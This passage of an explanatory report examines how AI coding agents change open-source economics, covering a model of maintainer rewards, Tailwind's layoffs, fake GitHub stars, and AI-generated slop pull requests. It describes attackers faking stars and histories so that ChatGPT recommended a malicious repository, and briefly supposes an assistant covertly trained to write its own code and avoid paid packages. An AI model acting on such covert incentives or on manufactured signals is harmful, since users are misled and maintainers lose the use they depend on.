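At the earlier stage, 16% more developers build something, but they compete for the same users, so the number of shared packages doesn't change. Developers keep more projects private, and the ones they share are slightly better.

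The 70% is an illustration, not a measurement. With 30% mediated use, entry would fall to 67% and users' welfare to 87%.

### How much mediated users would have to contribute

The damage is smaller if maintainers also get something from mediated use, such as payments from AI companies. Entry stays at or above its old level only if u^(3/8) × π^(5/4) is at least 1. With u = 1.49, the reward π can't fall below 1.49^(−0.3), or 88.7% of its old level. Making software easier to build can therefore make up for a loss of only about 11% of the reward.

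Let c be the reward from a mediated user as a share of the reward from a direct one. With 70% mediated use, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.7c. Setting this to 0.887 gives c = 0.84, so each mediated user would have to be worth 84% as much to the maintainer as a direct user.

Some rewards, such as a grant or a salary, don't depend on how people use a package. If mediated users contribute nothing, then by the same calculation 84% of the original reward must come from such sources. If half of the reward is independent of use, the condition becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7c) = 0.887, and mediated users have to contribute 68% as much as direct ones.

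However, the 84% threshold protects the number of developers, and users would be as well off as before AI at a lower one. At 84%, the model's users would be about 43% better off, because they keep most of the packages and gain the productivity. For the values used here, users' welfare is proportional to u^(9/8) × π^(3/4), and it stays at its old level if π falls to 55%, which happens when mediated users are worth 35% as much as direct ones.

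The difference matters for policy. If half of the reward does not depend on use and mediated users contribute nothing, entry falls to 68% and the number of shared packages to 65%, yet users' welfare rises by 14%.

### Values borrowed from other markets

Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of σ for open-source packages, so they took 1.5 from a study of how the variety of video games affects demand for consoles. They argue that packages are probably harder to substitute for one another than games are, which would make 1.5 an upper limit. That seems right for large frameworks, since moving a website from one to another can take months. It is less obvious for date pickers, where a dozen packages do nearly the same job.

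The value of θ comes from field experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26 to 56%. Today's agents can do far more than the assistants in those experiments. If they raise productivity more at the same level of mediated use, θ should be lower.

The next table repeats the example with other values. Data on GitHub stars suggest that γ is about twice σ, so the last two rows change both together. The number of shared packages is 30% in every row. The last two columns show how large the reward from a mediated user would have to be, as a share of the reward from a direct user, to keep entry or users' welfare at its old level.

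| Values | Entry | Users' welfare | To keep entry | To keep users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26% | 64% | 84% | 35% |
| θ = 4 | 25% | 57% | 88% | 48% |
| θ = 2 | 28% | 80% | 76% | 15% |
| β = 2/3 | 21% | 60% | 72% | 35% |
| σ = 1.2, γ = 2.4 | 24% | 50% | 84% | 45% |
| σ = 2.5, γ = 5 | 29% | 92% | 83% | 10% |

Entry collapses whatever the parameter values. The harm to users is much less certain, ranging from a loss of 8% to a loss of half, and the borrowed σ accounts for most of that range. Very productive assistants could leave users better off. With the original σ and 70% mediated use, users break even if the assistant makes them 2.23 times as productive on average, compared with 1.49 times in the example.

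### What the model leaves out

The model predicts that open source collapses as mediated use approaches 100%. This follows almost directly from the assumption that only direct users bring any reward, since nobody has a reason to share anything once there are no direct users left. Under that assumption, the mathematics shows that lower development costs can't prevent the collapse, but it doesn't test the assumption itself.

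Employer-paid work is the main reason to doubt it. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time. They include this kind of income in the extended version of the model, but argue that company and foundation funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source. It may well reach 35%, which would be enough to keep the model's users from losing out. That average can still hide large differences between packages, because companies mostly pay for work on the ones they use.

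In the model, each package also has a single developer. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that larger teams soften the losses, but they consider the effect small. A simplification that matters more in practice is that the developer decides only once whether to share the package. Real packages stay on the registry after their maintainers lose interest, so if rewards fall, programmers may notice slower bug fixes long before the number of packages declines. The model compares two steady states and does not predict when the change between them would happen.

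The model also holds the number of users fixed. If assistants bring in people who could never have used a package before, each maintainer may have more direct users even though direct users are a smaller share of the total. With 70% mediated use, total use would have to triple to keep entry at its old level.

In the model, every user needs a package. A real agent can write a small function itself, as Claude Code often did in Amplifying's tests. This would reduce the harm to users from a shortage of packages, but it would also take users away from the remaining maintainers.

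### Maintainers who work faster with AI

In the model, AI lowers the cost of building a project but not τ, the cost of maintaining it once it is public. Some maintainers, however, report that AI has also reduced their maintenance work. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes a 15-year-old WordPress plugin to which he made only seven commits in 2023. After four failed attempts at working with an agent, he found a way to hand over the chores he had been avoiding. He still reads every change and makes the decisions, but a review now takes minutes instead of an evening.

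The results depend heavily on the size of this saving. If τ halves in the example with 70% mediated use, the number of shared packages rises from 30% to 60% of its former level, and users' welfare from 64% to 83%. Average quality drops to 78%, because weaker projects can now cover their costs. With a lower τ, the model would fit the recent growth in new packages on npm and crates.io better than the original, which predicts no increase in shared packages at any stage.

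It isn't clear how many maintainers have had Balter's experience. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages with the most dependents. The share of their commits that declared AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many developers don't declare it, so the true share is probably higher, but the figure is little evidence that AI had taken over the upkeep of these packages by then. Other people's AI use can also raise τ, because somebody has to review the resulting pull requests.

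Working faster may not make the work more rewarding, either. In *AI and AGPL licensing* (2026), a programmer who had been using agents seriously for two months reports feeling more productive when supervising them carefully, but also more distant from coding. For someone who publishes code because they enjoy writing it, that distance reduces the reward even if every user still reads the documentation. Balter, however, enjoyed the work more, perhaps because the agents took over tasks he had disliked.

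### What happened to Tailwind

Tailwind Labs, the company behind Tailwind CSS, gave the toolkit away and sold ready-made page components. In November 2025 a developer proposed a version of the documentation that language models could read more easily. According to *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026), Adam Wathan turned it down in January 2026, the day after laying off three of the company's four engineers. He said the documentation was the only way people learned about the paid products, so fewer visits would mean even fewer sales. Revenue had declined so gradually that he had got used to it, until a forecast showed that the company would be unable to make payroll in about six months.

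Wathan estimated that traffic to Tailwind's documentation had fallen by about 40% from its peak, while Tailwind's popularity had roughly tripled over the same period. Visits relative to use had therefore fallen by roughly 80%. Koren and colleagues assume this kind of separation between use and visits.

But the fall in visits explains only part of the lost income. Traffic fell by 40% and revenue by close to 80%, so each visit seems to have brought in only about a third as much money as before, although the two figures may not start from the same date.

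Gooding's article points to two other causes. One commenter argued that AI can now produce the kind of components the company was selling, which would give even people who visited the site less reason to buy. The company also sold lifetime access, at $299 for one person or $979 for a team, so its keenest customers would never need to pay again. The model covers neither cause because it assumes that a direct user is worth as much as ever.

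PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable, Gumroad and Macroscope publicly promised sponsorship on 8 January, the day after the news spread. Several of these companies sell AI tools that write Tailwind code, so their sponsorship was an informal way for mediated use to bring in money. Yet the sponsors were also buying attention. Tailwind CSS's *Partners* page offers to put a sponsor's brand in front of tens of millions of developers, and one sponsor praises the exposure it gets from the home page. An agent that never opens the home page doesn't give that sponsor any of this exposure.

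In September 2026 the Tailwind Labs team joined Shopify, which provides online shops and builds its own products with Tailwind. Wathan (2026) reported in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the toolkit was installed more than 110 million times a week. The team will keep maintaining it under the same free licence but has stopped selling the paid products to new customers.

The business built on direct engagement ended, and Tailwind survived because Shopify took over the salaries. Few maintainers can count on such support. Shopify had an unusually strong reason to provide it, since its own products depend on Tailwind.

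### Other signs that use and engagement are separating

Public questions on Stack Overflow have declined in a similar way. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, whose work Koren and colleagues cite, found that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured the drop relative to Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The comparison makes it fairly likely that ChatGPT caused the drop.

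The effect on maintainers is less direct. A question on Stack Overflow may never reach the person who wrote the package, and losing repetitive questions could be a relief. But public answers showed people which packages were in use and who understood them well. That visibility helped some maintainers find work, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't provide it.

Staltz noted that searches for React date pickers fell by about 80% while downloads rose, which also suggests a shift toward mediated use. The figures are better evidence of the direction of this shift than of its size. The fall would mean that 80% of use was mediated only if searches tracked direct use perfectly and the number of users had stayed the same. Neither condition holds, since downloads include automated builds and a programmer can reach a package's page without using Google.

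Batikas found a small rise in forks after Copilot's wider release, which suggests that assistants don't reduce every kind of engagement. But Copilot's users still had to find packages and read about them, so the result fits the stage of the model in which developers have AI and users still deal with projects directly. A fork also brings a maintainer no income unless it leads to something else, such as a useful pull request.

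Some companies have gained from use mediated by AI. In *Tailscale catches AI tailwinds as it nears 40,000 paid business customers*, Nichols (2026) links the growth of Tailscale, which sells private networks to companies, to recommendations by AI agents. In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) reports that AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source company that sells hosting. Not all of those databases earn Supabase money, but an agent that picks its hosting creates an account that the company can later charge for.

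What a maintainer sells therefore seems to matter more than whether people use the software directly. A maintainer who runs a hosted service can charge when an agent uses it, but one who relies on people noticing an offer in the documentation cannot. Most packages don't involve a service that the maintainer could sell. For example, a function that compresses JavaScript runs on the user's own machine, and its maintainer usually doesn't know who installed it.

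### Sharing AI companies' revenue

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would pay maintainers part of their subscription revenue based on how much their assistants use each package. They argue that collecting audited figures would cost little because the companies can already see which packages their agents load. In the model, such payments raise c, the reward from a mediated user.

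Unlike the old system, the proposed payment based on use could reach the maintainers of indirect dependencies, which get few visitors even when many programs rely on them. The model also suggests that some subsidy would have made sense before AI, because developers receive only a small part of the value they create for users, and too few of them therefore enter even when all use is direct.

Nobody knows how large the payment would have to be, because π combines money with reputation and job offers, and no one has measured what a direct user is worth. At an illustrative rate of a hundredth of a cent per installation, Tailwind's 110 million installations a week would bring in about $570,000 a year, enough to employ a few engineers. Paying the same rate for every npm download in Sonatype's 2025 total would cost about $800 million, and much of that would pay for downloads by automated builds.

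A workable payment scheme would need a better measure of use than downloads. It could count the projects that add each package, but it would then have to divide the money between that package and its dependencies. Giving each an equal share would encourage maintainers to split one package into ten. Paying by any measure of use also gives people a reason to fake it, and an agent can easily create a thousand projects.

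A fee for each package used would also give AI companies a reason to avoid packages. An assistant that writes its own cache instead of installing a package would save its maker the fee, and a company could encourage this through training without telling anyone. A fixed share of revenue would avoid the problem, because the company would owe the same total however many packages its agents used. Measured use would then determine only how to divide the money.

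Even a fixed share requires AI companies to act together, because each benefits from well-maintained packages whether or not it contributes, and a company that pays alone puts itself at a disadvantage. People who run open models on their own computers pay no subscription to share. Koren and colleagues recognise that the scheme depends on coordination among AI providers, but this may be harder than the measurement they consider easy.

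The money would mostly go to packages that are already popular, because assistants tend to choose them. This would help keep essential code maintained. It would do little for the author of a good new package that language models have not yet been trained on, and in the economic model, the expected reward for such newcomers determines entry.

So far, AI companies have supported maintainers mainly by sponsoring or hiring them. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes a tool for running JavaScript and had no revenue, and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes popular Python tools. Bleasel notes that both companies could have copied the code for free, and concludes that they were paying for the people. Hiring maintainers avoids having to measure how much each package is used, but it lets each company decide which packages to support.

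## Field experiments on stars and downloads as signs of quality

A maintainer can't earn anything from a new package until it attracts users, and programmers often look at a package's stars and downloads before trying it. Both are easy to inflate. In two field experiments from 2023, researchers added up to 69 stars or 100 downloads to randomly chosen Python packages and detected no effect on later downloads. However, the star experiment was too small to rule out a large effect, and neither experiment tested how coding agents respond.

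### Why a signal is informative

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling theory holds that a signal is informative if it costs more to produce for those who lack the quality it stands for. Suppose looking trustworthy is worth B to a publisher, and 50 stars cost an honest publisher c₁ and a dishonest one c₂. If c₁ < B < c₂, only honest publishers will get the stars, so users can rely on the stars as a sign of honesty. Once c₂ falls below B, dishonest publishers will get them too.

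A signal that is cheap to buy can become misleading. Suppose ten of 100 new packages are malicious. If 30 of the safe packages earn 50 stars and none of the malicious ones do, every package with 50 stars is safe. If all ten attackers then buy 50 stars each, 10 of the 40 packages with 50 stars are malicious. That is 25%, compared with 10% of all the packages.

Stars were cheap to fake before coding assistants existed. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that traced suspected accounts in the fake-star market back to 2015. Prices start at about $0.10 per star. Orosz, of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, expects the price to rise as GitHub removes more fake stars.

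Faking downloads takes only a script. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026) describes an npm operation, tracked by the security company JFrog, that faked hundreds of millions of downloads to make its packages look trustworthy.

AI mostly makes download counts noisier, because agents and automated builds install packages without anyone intending to deceive. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows that daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for one week in spring 2026, then fell back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic. Claude Code's weekly count fell from about 13 million to 8 million at around the same time, after Anthropic began recommending a different way to install it.

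Stars and downloads can give opposite impressions of the same package. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building agents, lists Anthropic's toolkit with 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads a month. Microsoft's AutoGen has 57,500 stars but only 1.4 million downloads.

AI has probably weakened tidy documentation more than any other sign of quality. A clear description with working examples used to take hours and some understanding of the code, but an assistant can now write one in minutes for any package, including a malicious one. *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* (jacobsantos.pages.dev) describes malware repositories with AI-written READMEs and realistic code structures. Honest maintainers save the same time, so good documentation still helps users but is weaker evidence about who wrote it.

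A project's history is easy to copy even without AI. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes a copy of their own project that included every commit and listed Orchid as a contributor. The only change was an added link to an archive file. In the two copies that Orchid monitored, someone deleted and resubmitted this change every few hours, presumably to make the project look active.

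### Buying stars for new packages

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether extra stars bring a package more users. They found 622 packages newly listed on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 that had a public GitHub repository. They picked 100 at random, and 20 people, including the three researchers, starred all of them. The researchers also bought 50 stars from an online shop for each of 25 packages in this group.

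By 21 May, the median package that got only the acquaintances' stars had about 20 more stars than the control group, and the median package that also got the purchased stars had 69 more. The table compares median total downloads, excluding known bots. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Date in 2023 | Downloads without added stars | Difference with about 20 stars | Difference with about 69 stars |
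|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 44 | +4 (−13 to 21) | +5 (−42 to 52) |
| 20 August | 65 | +14 (−13 to 41) | −2 (−52 to 48) |
| 20 October | 84 | +13 (−35 to 61) | +10 (−50 to 70) |

Every interval includes zero, so the researchers found no significant effect, but the intervals are wide. In June, the larger dose could have added up to 52 downloads to a median of 44, so the experiment could have missed a doubling of downloads. For the smaller dose, it could have missed an increase of nearly half.

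The averages are even less informative because a few packages had very high download counts. One of the 25 packages with purchased stars was Google's firebase-functions, which had more than 500,000 downloads by the end of October. Google had announced Python support for the service two days before the experiment began, which probably explains the package's growth.

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers look beyond stars because a bad dependency can break their software. They cite an earlier experiment on a social news site, where fake upvotes attracted more upvotes for posts on some topics but not for posts about IT.

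A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone saw the stars. A package with 44 downloads in its first two months has few visitors to persuade. The researchers also kept the number of stars low enough to avoid GitHub's trending page, where a real campaign might reach most of its audience. By a later check, the median star count for the 25 packages had fallen from about 70 to 22, probably because GitHub had removed purchased stars.

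### Adding downloads with a script

The download experiment was much larger. Shen and colleagues sampled 50,000 PyPI packages and kept the 23,965 with at least five human downloads. They assigned 4,823 to treatment and 19,142 to control, then used a script to download each treated package 100 times in early June 2023. This raised the treated packages' median download count from about 20 to 100.

The gap between the groups stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for four months after the script stopped, though it should have kept growing if a higher count attracts users. The estimated change in the gap was zero downloads a day, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.1, so the effect on the median package was at most about 15 extra downloads over 145 days. The higher count also had no significant effect on stars, pull requests or other GitHub activity.

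The gap should have been close to 100, since adding 100 downloads to every package raises the median by 100. The researchers treat 75 as close enough, but some of the scripted downloads may not have counted. This doesn't affect the main result, which depends on whether the gap grew.

A more serious problem is that many users may never have seen the inflated numbers. PyPI's project pages did not show download counts in 2023, so a programmer had to look them up on another site, such as PyPI Stats. npm shows weekly downloads on each package's page, so the same experiment might have had a different result there.

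The experiment also provides little evidence about rare but large effects. For the average package, the interval runs from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more. The upper end would mean about 611,000 extra downloads per package over the whole period. An attacker may need only one large company to install a malicious package, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not detect such a rare event.

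Outside the experiment, packages with more downloads by people tended to get more of them later. That could easily be because good packages keep attracting users, an explanation that random assignment helps rule out.

### How common fake stars are

The most thorough count of fake stars covers July 2019 to December 2024. Hao He and colleagues made it with StarScout, a tool they built to search GitHub's public records for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star many of the same repositories within short periods.

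StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars, mostly from the second pattern. The researchers then found 18,617 repositories where suspected fake stars made up most of the new stars in at least one month and over 10% of the total. The share of such repositories peaked in July 2024, at 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

Some of these stars may be genuine, since a real person can open an account, star one project and never return. But by January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. StarScout also detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

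Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so the people most at risk were probably those who downloaded programs directly from GitHub. Only 229 of the 18,617 had a link to a package in a registry such as PyPI or npm. These packages had a median of 380 stars, far more than Shen and colleagues' experiment produced, yet 70% had no other package depending on them. Checking for dependents is therefore a useful way to test a high star count, although an attacker can create dependents too.

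He and colleagues also examined whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars. After two months the association became slightly negative. Repositories that buy stars may differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide.

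The two studies are compatible. For a repository that normally gains one real star a month, He and colleagues' estimate implies that 50 fake stars would bring less than one extra real star the following month. Shen and colleagues found no extra real stars, but their experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

*Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) describes cryptocurrency-stealing malware promoted with fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a campaign against gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, involved hundreds of thousands of stars. These individual campaigns show that the use of fake stars continues, but not whether it has become more common since 2024.

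*From 2,500 requests to 24* (Cuilty and Iyer, 2026) describes a new GitHub feature that gives a repository's star history without identifying who starred it. This may help users spot sudden jumps in stars. But a tool that uses only this data can't look for groups of accounts acting together, which is how StarScout found most of the suspected fake stars.

### Whether agents pay attention to stars

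Shen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to coding agents, which can install packages with little human scrutiny. They suggest giving agents a choice of packages and varying the star and download counts at random. Such a test would be inexpensive and would not mislead real users, but I found no published example.

The existing evidence is indirect. The packages that models suggested in the Stack Overflow study by Latendresse and colleagues typically had thousands of stars, but those models had no search tool and were probably reproducing names that were common in their training data. Buying stars today would not change what such a model has already learned. In the experiment by Twist and colleagues, models rarely chose the alternatives that were gaining stars faster.

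An agent that searches the web is a more likely target. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery* (Neely, Island, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Island into 88 malicious repositories with faked stars, forks and commit histories. One posed as a tool for connecting to Shopify. When the investigators asked ChatGPT for the best such tools, its top recommendations included this repository. Google's AI Overview also listed it.

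Island could not tell which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI. ChatGPT may have recommended the repository because its description matched the question, regardless of its stars. To test whether stars matter, researchers could show an agent two harmless packages that do the same job, then swap their star counts and see whether the agent's choice changes.

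Attackers are trying to reach people who use agents. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Those add-ons appeared over 600 times in public AI catalogues. A listing can look like an endorsement even if nobody checked the code.

### Contributions as evidence of skill

Programmers also use open-source work to show employers what they can do. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency", because GitHub displays them on people's profiles, which recruiters look at. Neil, who maintains an open-source project, suspects that many people now use AI to find small problems in projects they have never used, just to get credit for fixing them.

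Someone with almost no activity on GitHub since 2018 sent Neil's project three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the changes, which were correct. Neil closed all three without comment, unwilling to make the contributor list "a reward for asking a robot to fix typos". Neil thinks some people submit AI-generated security reports for credit too, since public vulnerability notices traditionally name whoever reported the problem.

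Neil is guessing at the contributors' motives, and a beginner might fix typos to learn how a project works. But the contributions would be poor evidence of skill whatever the motive. An accepted pull request used to show that someone could find a problem, understand the code and write a fix, but an agent can now do all three. This also weakens any rule that filters pull requests by the sender's record.

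Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, looks for this effect in the careers of developers who work on US public companies' open-source projects. Ye's theory is that AI makes coding more productive but also makes code a noisier sign of ability. In a simple version of such a model, an employer sees a developer's ability plus some random noise. The weight the employer should give to the code is

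variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the weight is a half. If AI triples the noise variance, the weight falls to a quarter, and the employer should rely more on other evidence. Developers who still need to prove themselves then have a reason to spend less effort on routine code and more on work that is harder for AI.

Ye compared developers before and after GitHub Copilot's general launch in June 2022. AI helps more with some programming languages than others, so Ye treated the quarter of developers whose usual languages benefited most as highly exposed. In this group, coding activity rose about 9% more for seniors (those with above-median time on GitHub) than for juniors. Projects led by highly exposed juniors were more novel than those led by seniors.

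Ye also matched the developers to their LinkedIn profiles. Highly exposed juniors became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers each quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative ones tended to get more senior jobs, and those who mainly wrote code more junior ones. Ye found no such effect for senior developers or for moves within a company.

This is consistent with weaker signalling, because a current employer already knows how good someone is, while a new one has to judge from public evidence. But Ye did not observe what recruiters looked at. Employers may instead need fewer people for routine coding now that AI can do much of it, which could affect hiring before existing staff. The data also mostly reflect the use of autocomplete, and agents may have changed the value of public code much more.

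If Ye is right, employers would be less sure who had done the work, so maintainers could lose some of the career benefits in Koren and colleagues' model even if everyone still used packages directly.

### What AI disclosure tells a user

Some commit messages include a disclosure, usually in a line at the end, that an AI tool helped write the commit. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* found such disclosures in 17,279 of the 589,798 commits (2.93%) made to the repositories it covered in the year to July 2026.

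This share partly reflects how the tools work. Claude Code accounted for 57% of the declarations, and commits that listed it as a co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. Other tools had no comparable jump. Ten repositories supplied 41% of the commits with declarations, while most active repositories had none.

A missing declaration is very weak evidence that a repository's contributors did not use AI. Of the 353 repositories that contained written instructions for coding agents, 125 had no declared AI commit all year. Some may have added the instructions without using an agent, but others probably used one and left no record.

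A declaration is more informative, but it doesn't show how much the AI wrote or whether a person checked the work. The same declaration can accompany a corrected typo or a new encryption routine. Neil's contributor accurately disclosed Claude's help in all three pull requests, but Neil couldn't tell from the disclosure whether the contributor had read the changes.

Disclosure also differs from the signals that Spence described because a careless contributor can delete the line in seconds. Contributors have more reason to do so if maintainers are suspicious of declared AI work. A project that rejected every change declared as AI work would mainly turn away people who were honest or had kept their tool's default settings.

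## Surveys and project records: the maintainers' workload

Coding assistants have made pull requests much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each one. In a Linux Foundation survey published in October 2026, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were AI slop, meaning generated changes of little value. Yet researchers who searched 10,000 popular repositories found pull requests that maintainers had explicitly flagged as slop in only 76 of them. The gap exists partly because slop is concentrated in a few projects and partly because most maintainers reject bad changes without calling them slop.

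### Why judging a change is still expensive

Suppose a contributor values an accepted pull request as much as five hours of their time. If the change takes four hours to write, writing it is only worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is above 80%. If an agent can produce it with three minutes of the contributor's attention, any chance above 1% is enough.

Maintainers spend more time per accepted change as the share of good changes falls. If each review takes 20 minutes and 80% of changes are good enough to accept, a maintainer spends 25 minutes per accepted change. If only 1% are good enough, that rises to more than 33 hours. Contributors spend none of this time, so it does not discourage them from submitting changes.

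The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) likewise observed after a Linux Foundation conference in May that the number of would-be contributors had "skyrocketed in many cases" while the number of maintainers had not.

Many maintainers use AI too, but part of their job is deciding whether a change belongs in the project. That decision depends on plans and past arguments that may not appear in the code. A maintainer who accepts a change also becomes responsible for any bugs it causes later, and the contributor may never come back.

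### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) noticed that maintainers often rename or label pull requests they consider slop. They therefore searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or similar wording in a label. The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959. One of the researchers checked them by hand and removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786.

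The oldest dates from July 2024, and there were very few until the autumn of 2025.

| Month opened | Flagged pull requests |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| June 2026 | 327 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

The last three months account for 56% of the total. The rise could reflect the spread of coding agents, but it could also reflect wider use of the word "slop". A maintainer who closed a bad AI-generated change in early 2024 probably wouldn't have used that label, so the search would have missed it. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound for this reason.

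Two projects account for 42% of the flagged pull requests. Hugging Face's transformers, a package for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python package for building command-line tools, had 291. The median affected repository had four or five. Click's count may reflect its rules as much as the quality of the pull requests it received. At least one was closed under a policy that bans all generative AI, and maintainers can use such a policy to reject even a good change.

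Most of the flagged changes were ordinary in size. The median change had one commit, touched two files and added 33 lines. The medians for commits and files are the same as in a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI assistants existed, so a maintainer can't spot slop by its size. A few enormous submissions raise the average to more than 1,400 added lines.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older study. That comparison is partly circular, since a maintainer who has just called a pull request slop is unlikely to merge it. Pull requests closed without merging stayed open for a median of about 6.5 hours and a mean of 3.25 days, but these figures don't measure how long anyone spent reading them.

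Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of submissions, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. About two thirds of submissions linked to an existing issue (a reported fault or request), so most contributors were at least trying to address something the project had discussed. In 4.1% of cases the contributor protested, sometimes by insisting that they had not used AI.

### The reasons maintainers gave

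Raskin and colleagues read the discussions and sorted the maintainers' stated reasons into categories. The table shows the most common categories and build failures, which were less common. A pull request can appear in more than one row.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
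| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Had no value for the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

According to the paper's text, maintainers gave no reason in most cases, but the 439 cases without one are only about a quarter of the total. Most of them came from two projects. In the other projects, roughly one in ten cases had no explanation. The researchers suspect fatigue, though a project may have a policy of not replying to these cases, or its maintainers may discuss them in private.

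Maintainers mentioned a failed build only 42 times, so automatic tests alone would not have removed much of this work. An agent could probably find duplicates and check whether someone had already fixed the problem. It would have more trouble recognising a working change that nobody wants.

"Looked AI-generated" is the weakest of these reasons, because the maintainer could be wrong about who wrote the code and AI-written code can be good. The dataset probably includes some changes that beginners wrote themselves, and it probably leaves out a much larger number of poor AI-generated changes that maintainers closed without comment or label.

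### The Linux Foundation survey

The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* asked a broader group of people about their own projects. It was open to contributors and maintainers whether or not they used AI, and 234 people responded. The survey took 15 to 20 minutes, and anyone who finished it received a discount on the foundation's courses.

In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published on 20 October 2026, 59% of maintainers reported more contributions since generative AI became common, as did 69% of maintainers of large projects (more than 50 contributors). Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and 31% in large projects.

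If 25% of pull requests are slop, a maintainer has a third more pull requests to look at than they would without slop. If 31% are slop, the increase is 45%. The increase in time spent could be much smaller if maintainers can dismiss slop quickly, as the short closing times in Raskin and colleagues' data suggest.

These are impressions, not counts. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% comes from 111 respondents, and that the foundation recruited participants through its newsletters, social channels, and partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. People fed up with slop may have been more willing to spend 20 minutes answering questions about AI.

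Large projects may get more slop because they are better known and because an accepted change to one looks best on a CV. Hilary Carter, who leads the foundation's research, writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that burnout has replaced code quality as the main concern of large projects' maintainers. Rudra reports the figures as 63% for burnout and 60% for quality. Even if all 234 respondents answered that question, the difference would be about seven people, so another sample could easily reverse the order.

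In large projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. But respondents who use AI said it cut their own review time by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). If that reduction were real and applied to every pull request, maintainers could review two thirds more pull requests in the same time.

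Both answers could be right. A generated change may be harder to judge than a handwritten one, even for a reviewer who has an assistant. A review can also take longer overall because the pull request waits in a longer queue. Self-reported savings are also unreliable. About one in five respondents said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

Many projects have no policy on AI use. Of the 119 people who answered a question about policy, 35% said their project formally allowed AI use and 10% said it banned AI contributions. Another 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had neither a policy nor plans for one. About a quarter had no way of checking AI-assisted contributions.

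Maintainers seem to want disclosure more than any other rule. In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many of the tools that companies use to run software on servers, over half of respondents wanted AI-assisted contributions always disclosed, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases (CNCF, 2026). In the Linux Foundation survey, only about one in five contributors said they never mention AI, whereas about 85% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data had no disclosure. The survey's respondents, who read the foundation's newsletters, are probably not the people sending most of the low-quality AI contributions.

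### What fifteen maintainers described

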